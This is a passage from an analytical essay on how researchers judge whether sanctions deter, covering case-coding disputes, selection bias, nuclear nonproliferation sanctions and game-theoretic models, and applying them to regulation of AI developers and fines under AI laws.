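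David Baldwin made a different objection in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* (1999/2000). Whether a government should impose sanctions depends on what they cost and how well the alternatives would work, so even an agreed success rate would not settle the question. A measure that works one time in twenty may be the best choice if the alternatives are war or a diplomatic protest. This limits how much a low success rate can prove, though it does not make a disputed coding any more reliable.

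### The case for written rules

Huth and Russett agreed that intentions matter, but their warning about hindsight applies directly to close reading without written rules. They could quote an earlier book in which Lebow accepted that scholars would interpret his criteria differently however many documents they had, and that a researcher facing conflicting interpretations must "adopt what appears to him the most convincing interpretation". For example, Fearon notes that Lebow and Stein changed their coding of the Munich crisis without changing their account of what had happened. They gave no detailed reason for the change, so another researcher could not have predicted it or made the same change in similar cases.

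Documents were also missing for several crises. Lebow and Stein said the challenger's intentions were uncertain in only one of Huth and Russett's cases, the dispute over western New Guinea. Huth and Russett asked how Lebow and Stein could be so sure about the other cases without the records they themselves considered essential.

Even a complete archive can mislead, because leaders have reasons to misdescribe their motives. Achen and Snidal warn that researchers should discount decision-makers' reports about themselves much more heavily than common sense suggests. A president who backed down may write in his memoirs that he never planned to fight. A chief executive who cancelled a release for fear of a fine may say that the company had always put safety first.

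These objections are strong, but they do not show that behaviour is the better evidence. Huth and Russett's rules made their coding easier to check, but Lebow and Stein could still reasonably ask whether it captured the right thing. *Rational Deterrence Theory Revisited* (1995) found the continuing dispute over successes and failures counterproductive, because each side could produce evidence for its own interpretation. *Practicing Coercion* even argues that Lebow and Stein's data support the theory's main hypotheses better than its defenders' data do, when both are used to test which conditions were necessary or sufficient for success. A low success rate therefore does not refute the theory by itself.

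Researchers can also combine close reading with written rules. They could decide in advance which documents would show that an actor had planned a forbidden act. An assistant could then remove everything that reveals the outcome, and two coders could judge whether the actor had planned the act from the earlier documents alone. This would reduce hindsight bias, although coders might still recognise a famous case.

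### Tracing the steps

Process tracing is a method for testing an explanation within a single case. The researcher lists the steps by which a cause would have produced the outcome, then looks for evidence of each step and for signs that something else was responsible. Levy reports in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy* that Alexander George considered process tracing indispensable for case studies meant to test or develop a theory.

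Fearon's account of July 1914 shows how this can work. Germany was backing Austria against Serbia, and one question is whether a British warning could have restrained the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. The diary of his assistant, Kurt Riezler, suggests that at the start of the crisis Bethmann Hollweg thought a local war and a wider war against Russia and France were about equally likely, and that a war against Britain as well was possible but less likely.

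Britain gave several hints in late July, but the German government tended to discount them. A clearer warning reached Berlin on the night of 29 July. Bethmann then cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint, but gave up when he learned that Russia was mobilising.

Huth and Russett's data classify the crisis as a failed attempt by Russia to deter Austria and Germany. Judging by the sequence of cables, a British threat probably did influence Bethmann, but too late and too briefly to prevent the war. Timing alone does not prove that the warning caused the cables, and Fearon notes that Riezler's evidence matters only if it is reliable. Still, a researcher can compare the diary with the telegrams, which are dated and which other governments received.

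Applied to an AI developer, process tracing would require evidence for each step between the regulator's threat and the decision.

| What the study needs to establish | Records that could help |
|---|---|
| The developer planned the forbidden act before the threat | Board papers, release schedules, contracts for computing power |
| The people making the decision knew about the threat | Briefings for directors, messages forwarding the regulator's letter |
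| They thought the regulator might carry it out | Internal estimates of the likely penalty, money set aside for a fine |
| The threat changed their decision | Minutes and draft plans from before and after it, testimony from people who were present |

Suppose a company's board approves a release for 1 June without a required test. On 10 May the regulator threatens to ban the product, and on 12 May the board postpones the release and orders the test. That would be good evidence of deterrence, especially if the minutes record a discussion of the ban. But if messages from 8 May show that engineers had found a serious fault and asked for a delay, the threat may have made no difference. If the board had postponed the release on 9 May, the regulator's threat could not have been the reason, though the company might have expected it.

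Each kind of record has its own weaknesses. Board papers are often brief, and lawyers may have written them with a future court case in mind. Internal messages are usually more candid, but the employee who writes "we'll get sued for this" may have no say in the decision. Witnesses can explain what the documents leave out, but they may forget, protect themselves or repeat the company's public account. A statement is more convincing when it harms the speaker's interests, as when an executive admits under oath that the company would have skipped a safety test if the regulator had not intervened.

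Records of the most useful discussions may be the hardest to obtain. A company worried about a penalty will usually ask its lawyers how likely the penalty is, and in many countries it can keep their advice confidential. Courts and legislatures can force companies to hand over other records, but they usually do so when they suspect a company has broken a rule. A company that dropped a dangerous plan because it feared a fine is unlikely to receive such a demand.

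## Looking for the violations that never happened

Counting and close reading both start with an actor that has already made a move, such as a government that has threatened its neighbour or a developer that has announced a release. They miss the actors that considered a move and decided against it. Fearon argues that this omission biases the list of cases as well as shortening it, because the actors that stay out differ from those that go ahead. A study of the remaining confrontations can therefore make an effective threat look useless.

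### Who enters a crisis

In the simplest account of deterrence, a challenger decides whether to attack and a defender decides whether to fight back. The more the challenger expects resistance, the less likely it is to attack. Fearon accepts this but adds two earlier decisions. The challenger first decides whether to make a threat, and the defender then decides whether to answer with a threat. Huth and Russett's 58 crises include only cases in which both sides made threats.

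Making a threat is risky because a leader who sends troops to a border and then brings them home may face criticism from voters or the ruling party. Political scientists call this an audience cost. Leaders who care little about the dispute are the most likely to incur it, since they will probably back down if they meet resistance. Leaders who would rather fight than give way have less reason to fear it. Weakly motivated leaders are therefore more likely than determined ones to drop out at each stage of a crisis.

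How many challengers drop out depends on how likely they thought resistance was beforehand. Huth and Russett's condition for an attack, *p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *G* > *N*, gives a rough idea. Let *W*, the value of an attack that meets resistance, again be −100 and *N* be 0. A challenger that sees a 10% chance of resistance attacks when *G*, the value of an unresisted attack, is more than about 11. If it sees a 60% chance, *G* has to be more than 150. Challengers whose *G* is between 11 and 150 would therefore attack if they expected the lower chance of resistance, but not the higher one.

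Suppose a challenger expects resistance and makes its threat anyway. The defender can infer that the challenger is serious and that bluffing would be dangerous. If the defender still responds with a threat, that threat is probably sincere. But the challenger had already accounted for this response, so it learns little from the defender's threat, which will probably fail.

If leaders expect no resistance, even weakly motivated ones will mount a challenge. The defender knows this and may bluff, which makes its threat less credible. The threat still has a good chance of working, because many of these challengers will not accept even a modest risk of war.

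Across a list of crises, then, Fearon's argument implies that threats should fail most often where they are most credible, even though a more credible threat would be more likely to work in any one crisis. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on ordinary wards because they were sicker when they arrived.

If Fearon is right, many of the challengers that Lebow and Stein dropped as not serious were the easiest to stop, which would explain why the success rate fell from 34 of 58 to 2 of 10. But their standard of evidence alone could also have caused the drop. An actual attack usually leaves more evidence of planning than a challenge that came to nothing, so a researcher who requires such evidence will keep more failures than successes. Ten cases are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

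### Germany in 1903 and 1914

Fearon illustrates the argument with two crises that Germany chose to enter. In the first, Germany used gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts and compensate Germans who had lost property in a civil war. Germany expected little trouble from the United States. In November 1902 the American secretary of state John Hay had told Germany and Britain that his government would not oppose the use of force if they took no territory.

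The United States then concentrated a large naval force in the Caribbean, and President Theodore Roosevelt and his diplomats issued veiled warnings. Historians still disagree about whether Roosevelt also gave the German ambassador a private ultimatum. Few would say he was clearly ready for war with Germany, but Germany agreed to arbitration in 1903.

In July 1914 German leaders supported Austria's ultimatum to Serbia knowing that Russia might well intervene. Reports of Russian military preparations reached Berlin from 26 July, and by 30 July German leaders had little doubt that Russia would fight. The Russian threat was much more credible than the American one had been, but it did not deter them.

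The same pattern appears within the 1914 crisis. Austria expected Serbia to reject the ultimatum, so Serbia's mobilisation was entirely believable and changed nothing. Germany took Britain's signals less seriously than Russia's, yet Britain's late warning briefly led the German chancellor to urge restraint.

Fearon calls the comparisons within July 1914 "supportive rather than decisive", partly because they depend on what would have happened if Britain had spoken up sooner. The comparison with 1903 is weaker still because Germany had more at stake in 1914, when its main ally was in trouble, than in a dispute over Venezuelan debts. The selection argument explains the difference only if Germany was willing to enter the Venezuelan dispute over so little because it expected no resistance. Hay's assurance makes this plausible, but two crises are too few to establish it.

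Fearon also checked the argument against Huth's data. If the argument is right, any factor that leads a challenger to expect resistance before a crisis should be associated with failed threats once a crisis begins. Defenders were more likely to fight for protégés that were allied or nearby, and their threats failed more often in those cases, as predicted. Arms transfers also fit the prediction, since defenders that supplied more arms were less likely to fight and their threats succeeded more often. Trade did not fit, because defenders were more likely to fight for their trading partners but their threats also succeeded more often.

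### An example with 100 developers

Suppose 100 developers would all break a safety rule if nobody threatened them. Sixty are weakly motivated and 40 are determined. The government then credibly threatens sanctions, and 55 of the weakly motivated developers decide not to break the rule. The other five break it anyway, as do all 40 determined developers. The government sanctions these 45, and only the five weakly motivated developers stop.

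A researcher who studies the imposed sanctions will find five successes in 45 cases, or 11%. But only 40 developers complete a violation, compared with 100 without the threat, so the policy has reduced violations by 60%.

The table compares this with two other situations. In one, developers find the announcement less credible, so only 20 stay out because of it. In the other, 55 of the developers never wanted to break the rule.

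| | Credible threat | Less credible threat | Credible threat, but 55 never wanted to violate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would violate without a threat | 100 | 100 | 45 |
| Stay out because of the threat | 55 | 20 | 0 |
| Start a violation | 45 | 80 | 45 |
| Stop once sanctions begin | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Complete the violation | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Observed success of imposed sanctions | 11% | 50% | 11% |
| Reduction in completed violations | 60% | 60% | 11% |

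When the threat is less credible, imposed sanctions look more than four times as successful, although the same number of developers complete a violation. The weakly motivated developers give up after sanctions are imposed instead of when they are threatened.

The last column poses a bigger problem for the selection argument. The public record is the same as in the first column, with 45 sanctions and five successes, but the threat deterred nobody. A low success rate is therefore compatible with a policy that prevents most violations and with one that prevents very few. To tell them apart, a researcher needs evidence about the 55 developers that committed no violation.

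### Nuclear programmes that never began

The political scientist Nicholas Miller looked for this kind of evidence in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), which examines American sanctions against countries seeking nuclear weapons. He developed the argument in a book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), which he discusses with Saunders, Coe and colleagues in *Roundtable XI-9* (2019).

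Sanctions seem mostly to have failed when judged only by cases in which a nuclear weapons programme was already under way. Miller found that they succeeded in three of 22 such cases, or 14%. The failures include sanctions on South Africa from 1975 to 1982, on Pakistan in 1977–78 and on North Korea from 2002.

But Miller also studied countries that had no such programme. He statistically analysed which countries in a global sample pursued nuclear weapons between 1950 and 2000. He expected sanctions to deter a country if it depended heavily on the United States and believed the threat. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* treats dependence as both economic and military. According to the political scientist Andrew Coe, the book looks at trade with the United States, American economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country.

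Miller treats 1976 as the year when American threats of sanctions over nuclear weapons became credible. The United States had rarely made such threats before the mid-1960s. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Congress passed laws that required penalties for countries that took certain steps towards a bomb, and the government began imposing sanctions regularly. A country considering a programme in 1980 therefore had much better reason to expect a penalty than one in 1960.

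The 1976 dividing line also helps test a rival explanation, that countries relying on American troops may feel less need for nuclear weapons of their own. Relying on those troops should have restrained them both before and after 1976, whereas the threat of sanctions should have restrained them mainly afterward.

Miller found that countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after 1976. In his reply to Saunders and colleagues, he adds that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme since the late 1970s, while several other countries have. The programmes that remained were mostly in countries with little to lose from American sanctions, which would explain why sanctions rarely stopped them.

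South Korea and Taiwan were exceptions. Both depended heavily on the United States, and both gave up their programmes under American pressure. Miller argues that they had started before the new laws, when they had little reason to expect sanctions, and reconsidered once the laws made sanctions more likely.

Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the book's reviewers, compares this to the stock market. If investors expect a rise in interest rates, share prices move before the announcement and hardly change afterwards. Prices move sharply only when the announcement surprises investors. Sanctions can also surprise a government by costing more than it expected. Fuhrmann thinks this helps explain why Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down under broad international sanctions.

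The evidence on Taiwan is open to other explanations. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, suggests that Taiwan may have believed earlier American threats but continued because it feared the United States would abandon it anyway, or because it thought it could hide the programme. The United States also acted to stop or limit transfers of sensitive nuclear technology to both countries. Part of the success may therefore have come from prevention, because a government cannot easily continue a programme without the equipment.

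### Other explanations for the restraint

Several other things changed at about the same time as American sanctions policy. One was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of the world's countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, which came into force in 1970. Fuhrmann points out that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 may partly reflect the treaty's effect. Adding a separate marker for the years after 1970 would do little to separate the two effects, because the years after 1970 and the years after 1976 overlap almost completely.

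Miller replies that countries that had ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, but that dependence on the United States still made a difference after he controlled for ratification. He also notes that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was in force but the sanctions laws were not. This is good evidence that the treaty alone was not enough, but weaker evidence against the possibility, which Miller accepts, that its influence grew as more countries joined.

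In the mid-1970s the main countries exporting nuclear technology also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sensitive sales. If these restrictions made it harder to build a bomb, fewer countries would have started programmes even without the threat of sanctions.

Miller doubts this because export controls should have affected all countries. The Soviet Union, Japan and the main European exporters all belonged to the group, yet new programmes stopped only among countries aligned with the United States. That is a strong reply, but another of his points complicates it. Before 1980, America's European allies sold technology for producing bomb material to countries including Pakistan, Iraq, Taiwan and Brazil. He finds no clear case of a European government doing so after 1980. Miller presents this as a success for American policy, but it also made supplies scarcer in the same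 years that the threat of sanctions became more credible.

The historian Jayita Sarkar questions how credible the threat was. President Carter waived restrictions so that India could continue to receive nuclear fuel, and the United States largely ignored Pakistan's programme while it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Miller agrees that enforcement was uneven but says that the United States threatened and used sanctions much more often after 1964 than before, including against its allies. Deterrence depends on whether other governments expected a waiver for themselves, and there is little direct evidence about that. Macdonald notes that Miller often judges whether a threat was credible by whether the target complied. Miller acknowledges that more internal documents from these governments would have improved the book, but many remain classified or are in languages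 he could not use.

Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the American think tank CNAS, raises a further problem. Schelling's point that a threat deters only if stopping makes the target safe applies to sanctions too. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but severe sanctions stayed in place. North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years while the United States repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its leader. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran despite evidence that Iran was complying with its nuclear agreement.

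Miller's remedies include involving Congress earlier in nuclear agreements, making sanctions relief prompt and valuable, and not delaying it over unrelated disputes. But doubt about whether sanctions will be lifted also affects how to read his 14% success rate. A government that has already started a programme may refuse to stop because it is determined, as the selection argument implies, or because it thinks the sanctions will continue whatever it does. Either would produce a low success rate, but only the first is a sign that weakly motivated governments have not started programmes.

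### Threats that worked before sanctions began

Some actors back down after a specific threat but before the sanction begins. These cases are easier to find than programmes that never started, because somebody usually reported the threat.

In *Talking to the Hand*, Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) used the TIES data to follow 625 threats of economic sanctions made between 1945 and 2005. In 134 cases (21%), the target gave in at least partly before the sender (the government making the threat) imposed any sanctions. Senders imposed sanctions in 285 of the remaining 491 cases, and the target gave in at least partly in 93 of those (33%). A researcher who looked only at imposed sanctions would have missed 134 of the 227 cases (59%) in which the target gave in.

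These figures show that threats can work without being carried out, but not that only determined targets were left afterwards. If only determined targets had been left, one might expect imposed sanctions to succeed less often than threats, but they succeeded more often. The comparison is complicated because senders chose which threats to carry out. They dropped 206, perhaps where they saw little chance of success.

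Morgan and Kobayashi tested the reasoning behind the selection argument directly. In their model, the sender does not know whether a target is weak or tough, and a weak target may hold out hoping the sender will mistake it for a tough one. They drew six predictions from the model and found little support for them.

The model predicts that senders will be less likely to impose sanctions that would be very costly for the target, because a target that holds out despite such a threat is probably tough and imposing the sanctions would be a waste. In fact, senders were more likely to impose them. The model also predicts that threats will succeed more often when the issue matters more to the sender, but they succeeded less often. Threats did work better when sanctions would cost the sender little, as the model predicts, but this result was no longer statistically significant once Morgan and Kobayashi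 controlled for other factors.

Morgan and Kobayashi conclude that senders and targets seem to pay much less attention to each other than the theory assumes. However, their measures were crude. They assumed that an issue mattered greatly to the sender if it concerned security, such as a territorial dispute or an arms shipment. Targets may find it harder to give way on these issues whatever they think of the sender's resolve, which could explain why these threats failed more often. The results weaken the case for this bargaining model, but they do not show that threats never deter. Morgan and Kobayashi accept that many processes could explain why threats sometimes work.

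### Building expectations into a statistical model

Signorino and Tarar estimated the challenger's decision together with the defender's, where most statistical studies of deterrence estimate it on its own.

Let *D* be how much more the defender values fighting than giving in. With the uncertainty in the model set to a standard size, the chance that the defender fights is

*p* = Φ(*D* / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model then uses *p* to estimate the chance that the challenger attacks:

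Φ([*p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *G* − *N*] / √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)² + 1))

The top of the fraction is the gain the challenger expects from attacking. For example, let *W* be −2, *G* be 1 and *N* be 0. If the defender is indifferent between fighting and giving in, *D* is 0, *p* is 50% and the chance of an attack is about 34%. If *D* rises to 1, *p* rises to 76% and the chance of an attack falls to about 16%.

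Some of the results fit the selection argument. For example, both sides were more willing to fight when there was an alliance. Signorino and Tarar suggest that challengers knew an alliance made resistance likely, so only those ready for war started a crisis. They also consider whether challengers targeted allied countries when they expected the defender to break its promise. They think this is less likely because defenders usually did fight for their allies, so the challengers would have had to be wrong repeatedly.

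In the model, stronger deterrence can also lead to more open conflict. Signorino and Tarar calculated the chance of war in three hypothetical crises. When the defender's side had half the challenger's forces, the chance was 2%, because the defender would almost certainly give in. It rose to 96% when the defender's side had three-quarters of the challenger's forces, enough for the defender to fight but not enough to deter the attack. When the defender's side had a 25% advantage, the chance fell to 24%. Trade and arms transfers also increased with each crisis, by far the most in the third, so the balance of forces may not account for the whole change. Similarly, a regulator that becomes willing to sue may face more court cases at first, even if it later deters most violations.

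As a further check, Signorino and Tarar estimated their model again without two of the crises, and it predicted both outcomes correctly. In 1937, Japan matched the Soviet Union's troop numbers in a border dispute in north-east China, and the Soviet Union withdrew. A year later, Japan had only half as many troops as the Soviet Union in a similar dispute, and the two countries fought.

Signorino and Tarar's result on alliances is what selection would produce, but they could not observe or test selection itself because their 58 crises include no challengers that stayed out. They acknowledge this limit and note that modelling the earlier decisions would require a major effort to collect data.

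### What would count against the argument

The selection argument can become impossible to refute. A supporter can treat a high success rate among imposed sanctions as evidence that sanctions are effective, and explain a low one by saying that the threat has already deterred everyone who could be deterred. To avoid this, researchers need to say in advance what they would expect to see if the argument were wrong.

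| Prediction | What would count against it | Equivalent for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| When a threat becomes credible, fewer vulnerable actors start the forbidden act, while others change less | Vulnerable and protected actors start at the same rates as before | After a law introduces large fines, developers that earn most of their income in that country plan as many forbidden releases as before, or cut back no more than developers that earn almost nothing there |
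| Imposed sanctions work best on actors that did not expect them | Sanctions work equally well on actors that knew about them before starting | Developers that began a project before the law are no more likely to stop than those that began it afterwards |
| Actors that go ahead despite a credible threat are unusually determined | They had no more to gain, and no less to lose, than those that held back | Developers that break the rule were no shorter of money, and no closer to losing to a rival, than those that obeyed it |
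| When a threat becomes less credible, weakly motivated actors start to violate | The number of violations stays the same | A government cuts its enforcement staff, developers know about it, and no more of them skip the required tests |

Miller's study is most relevant to the first two rows. Countries vulnerable to sanctions became less likely to start nuclear programmes, but other changes in nuclear policy happened at the same time. South Korea and Taiwan gave way to sanctions they had not expected, but that result rests on very few cases. Fearon's results on trade and the failed predictions in *Talking to the Hand* count against parts of the argument, though neither tests whether actors stayed out.

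A study of AI developers would need a measure of vulnerability to replace trade, aid and troops. The measure could use the share of a developer's income that comes from the country making the threat, whether the developer's data centres are there, and whether it relies on chips that the country's government can withhold. The researcher should fix this measure before checking which developers broke the rule. Otherwise the researcher could easily decide that every developer that obeyed must have been vulnerable.

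Researchers need to measure motivation just as carefully. If the only evidence that a developer was determined is that it ignored a sanction, the third prediction is true by definition. Better evidence would predate the sanction, such as the developer's cash reserves, its promises to investors, or a rival's announced release date.

The last prediction may offer the clearest test, because a cut in enforcement can happen without any change in the technology or the law. But researchers would have to detect violations equally well before and after the cut. If the staff who punish violations also find them, recorded violations could fall even as real ones rise. So an independent group would have to keep checking releases at the same rate, including those by developers nobody suspected.

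## Reasoning from incentives instead of cases

Researchers know far more about executions than about sanctions on AI developers. American states have had different death penalty laws for decades, with figures for executions and homicides in each. Even so, a National Research Council committee chaired by the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) that the research was "not informative" about whether capital punishment lowers the homicide rate, raises it or has no effect. The council had reached a similar conclusion in 1978.

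Decades of data on a whole country were not enough to settle that question, so a few years of data on a few AI companies are unlikely to show whether sanctions deter unsafe AI development. Some researchers therefore ask what a developer would gain and lose by breaking a rule, instead of relying on past cases.

### Why the committee rejected the evidence

Some of the studies concluded that executions save many lives, others that they cause more homicides, and others that they make no difference. The committee found flaws common to all of them.

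Even in the states that execute the most people, most convicted murderers receive long prison sentences. A useful study would therefore measure how much the risk of execution adds to the deterrent effect of prison. No study accounted for the severity of prison sentences, although a state that executes more people may also imprison murderers for longer.

The studies also relied on guesses about what potential murderers believe. Only 15% of the people sentenced to death since 1976 had been executed, and courts had overturned many of the other sentences. Researchers disagreed about how to calculate the risk of execution, and the committee doubted that a potential murderer could calculate it.

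Finally, the researchers needed strong assumptions to reach a single estimate. Some assumed that penalties varied between states as if by chance, or that every state would respond to them in the same way. Nobody could check these assumptions, because nobody can observe how many murders a state would have had under a different law.

An AI study would face the same difficulties. A developer that risks a fine may also risk lawsuits and the loss of customers, so a researcher would have to separate the effect of the fine from the effects of those other risks. There is also little evidence about how likely developers think they are to be fined.

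The committee stressed that a lack of evidence does not count for or against deterrence. It asked for research on how people perceive penalties and for methods with weaker assumptions, even if they produce a range instead of a single number. It did not recommend replacing data with theory, and its criticism of assumptions that nobody can check also applies to models of incentives.

### A race between two developers

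*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a model because data on competition between AI developers were not easily accessible. In the model, two developers work through *W* rounds to become the leader in some field of AI. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which they share if they finish together. Each developer also earns a smaller income from its products in each round.

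In every round, each developer chooses to work safely or unsafely. Safe work costs extra and moves the developer forward one step. Unsafe work avoids that cost and moves the developer forward *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. If *s* is 1.5, an unsafe developer finishes a 100-step race in about 67 rounds.

Unsafe work carries two risks. The first is a disaster in which the developer loses everything it has earned. The chance of this is *r* for a developer that always works unsafely, and half that for one that works unsafely half the time. The second risk is that somebody discovers the unsafe work during a round, and the developer loses its income from that round.

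Han and colleagues then model a population of developers that race in pairs and tend to adopt the strategies of those that earn more. Some developers always work safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. This approach, called evolutionary game theory, shows which strategies spread.

Suppose the race has 100 rounds, the prize is 10,000, *s* is 1.5 and *r* is 60%. Leaving out the small income from each round, the average payoffs per round are:

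| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Unsafe developer | 60 | 30 | 90 |

Two safe developers earn 50 each, while two unsafe ones earn only 30 each, so the unsafe pair would be better off if both worked safely. But in a large population the strategy with the higher total payoff tends to take over, and that is unsafe development, because a safe developer always loses the race to an unsafe one.

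The same reasoning gives two thresholds. Developers are better off if they all work safely when

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*

but safe development spreads only when

*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

With *s* at 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger to themselves is enough to make developers work safely. Between 33% and 78%, they would all gain from working safely but drift into unsafe work, so regulation could help. Below 33%, unsafe work spreads and earns developers more on average, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm there.

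That last conclusion depends on whose losses count. The model measures welfare by the developers' average payoff. If a disaster also harmed the public, a government could have good reason to forbid unsafe work even when *r* was well below 33%.

Adding more developers widens the middle range, because a single unsafe developer can win the race. Developers that copy their rival's last move do not help in a short race, because they are already behind by the time they respond.

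The chance of discovery makes little difference in a short race. In Han and colleagues' main example, the two developers share an income of 4 in each round and safe work costs 1. Even if discovery were certain in every round, the safe developer's total would rise only from 50 to 54, well below the unsafe developer's 90. In the basic condition, *p* would then be 1, but *S* would be tiny compared with the prize.

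If the race takes a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 a round and the regular income matters much more. A 5% chance of discovery in each round is then about enough for developers that always work safely to replace those that never do. An inspector who can only take away this month's sales might therefore influence a company that expects decades of steady competition, but not one that expects to dominate the market next year.

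### Punishment that slows a developer down

Speed decides the short race, so *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines punishments that slow developers down. It adds a developer that works safely but slows down any rival that has worked unsafely, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research. Punishing a rival also slows the punisher. A regulator that suspended a company's work would have a similar effect on the company, although the regulator is not in the race.

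In the example above, with *r* at 60%, suppose the punisher gives up as much speed as it takes from its rival. Two punishers have no reason to punish each other, so each earns 50. Against an unsafe rival, a punisher earns almost nothing, so its total is about 50.

| Cut in the unsafe developer's speed | Its payoff against a punisher | Its payoff against another unsafe developer | Total | Strategy that spreads |
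|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 90 | Unsafe |
| Half | 30 | 30 | 60 | Unsafe |
| Three-quarters | 15 | 30 | 45 | Punishing |
| Complete stop | 0 | 30 | 30 | Punishing |

Punishment works here even though it slows the punisher as much as it slows the target. The punisher was going to lose to an unsafe rival anyway, so it gives up little by slowing down. In most other models of cooperation, punishment helps only if it harms the punisher much less than the target. A weak punishment achieves nothing in this example, because the unsafe developer still wins the prize, only later.

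If punishment brings unsafe developers to a complete stop, safe development spreads throughout the middle range, from 33% to 78%. But if a punisher can slow its rival a great deal while hardly slowing itself, it wins the race, and its strategy spreads even when disasters are unlikely. With *r* at 20%, two unsafe developers would earn 60 each and two safe ones 50, so the punishment makes developers poorer on average. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

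They suggest rewarding safe developers when nobody knows how great the risk is, and punishing unsafe ones when it is clearly high. In the model, rewards do not suppress useful development when the risk is low, but in the middle range they usually reduce unsafe work less than punishment does. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) describes another option, punishing only developers that voluntarily promise to work safely and then break the promise. In the model, this greatly reduces unsafe work in the middle range without affecting low-risk development.

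### When more developers can break the rule

The race model has a fixed set of competitors, but the number of companies able to build a dangerous system can grow. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, models this growth. Once one developer has demonstrated a capability, others can usually reproduce it more cheaply as chips and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Each actor weighs the capability's value to it against the cost, so as the cost falls, more actors find it worth having and the authorities have more of them to watch.

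Suppose a regulator can thoroughly investigate ten developers a year. If 20 developers can break the rule, each faces a one in two chance of an investigation. If falling costs raise that number to 200, the chance falls to one in 20. Even if every investigation of a violator leads to a sanction, the sanction needed to outweigh a $50 million gain rises from $100 million to $1 billion. A sanction can therefore stop deterring developers even if the law and the regulator's budget stay the same.

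Export controls and similar measures slow this process by keeping costs high, but Sytsma does not expect them to contain it permanently. He recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. He would use the delay to develop defences and to control the other things an actor needs to turn an AI capability into harm.

More monitoring does not always help, however. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* models a company that can respond to a sanction by redesigning its product, which forces the regulator to detect the new violation from scratch. If fines have an upper limit, the company may keep doing this indefinitely. Extra monitoring changes the company's behaviour only above a certain level of investment, and below that level it may only give the regulator more work.

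### The penalties on the books

The highest fine in a law gives an upper limit for the part of *S*, the cost of the sanction, that comes from fines.

The table compares these limits with the revenue of one developer, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its chief financial officer put its annualized revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025*, 2026). The last column assumes a one-in-ten chance of receiving the highest fine.

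| Law | Status in December 2026 | Highest fine | Share of $20 billion | *p* × *S* when *p* is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | In force | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% ($600 million) | $60 million |
| California's SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | $100,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Pending, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.005% or 0.015% | $100,000 or $300,000 |
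| RAISE Act 2.0 | Proposed | $1 million a day for a first violation, $3 million a day for later ones | 0.15% or 0.45% after 30 days | $3 million or $9 million after 30 days |

The New York figures come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and, for the proposed law, the trade publication PYMNTS. Annualized revenue is extrapolated from a shorter period, so OpenAI's actual 2025 turnover would have been lower, and so would the EU maximum.

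If a developer would gain $50 million from an untested release and sees a one in ten chance of punishment, the penalty must be $500 million to deter it. Only the EU maximum is anywhere near that. The RAISE Act's $3 million penalty would be less than the developer's gain even if punishment were certain, and so would the $10 million and $30 million penalties in an earlier version of the bill, which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes.

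Daily fines can grow much larger, but at $3 million a day it would take 167 days to reach $500 million. Their effect also depends on when they start accruing. If they accrue from the violation, a developer that hides it for six months owes a large sum when the regulator finds out. If they accrue from the regulator's notice, the developer can stop that day and pay very little. Fines that accrue from notice would be better at compelling a developer to stop than at deterring it from starting. A draft federal law would also allow penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

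However, the $50 million example may not fit New York's law. The RAISE Act mostly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and model reports, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A company that skips a routine report might save $200,000 in staff time. A $1 million fine would outweigh that if the chance of punishment were above one in five. But if reporting an incident would lose the company $20 million in business, it would still save money by hiding the incident.

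*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar calculation for India's data protection law. A company saves 100 million rupees a year by not complying, but risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and 1 billion in reputational damage. With a 15% chance of a breach that the authorities detect and punish, its expected loss is 525 million rupees. Even a 3% chance would make compliance worthwhile. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that when the fine is large compared with the cost of complying, a regulator gains more from detecting violations than from raising the maximum fine.

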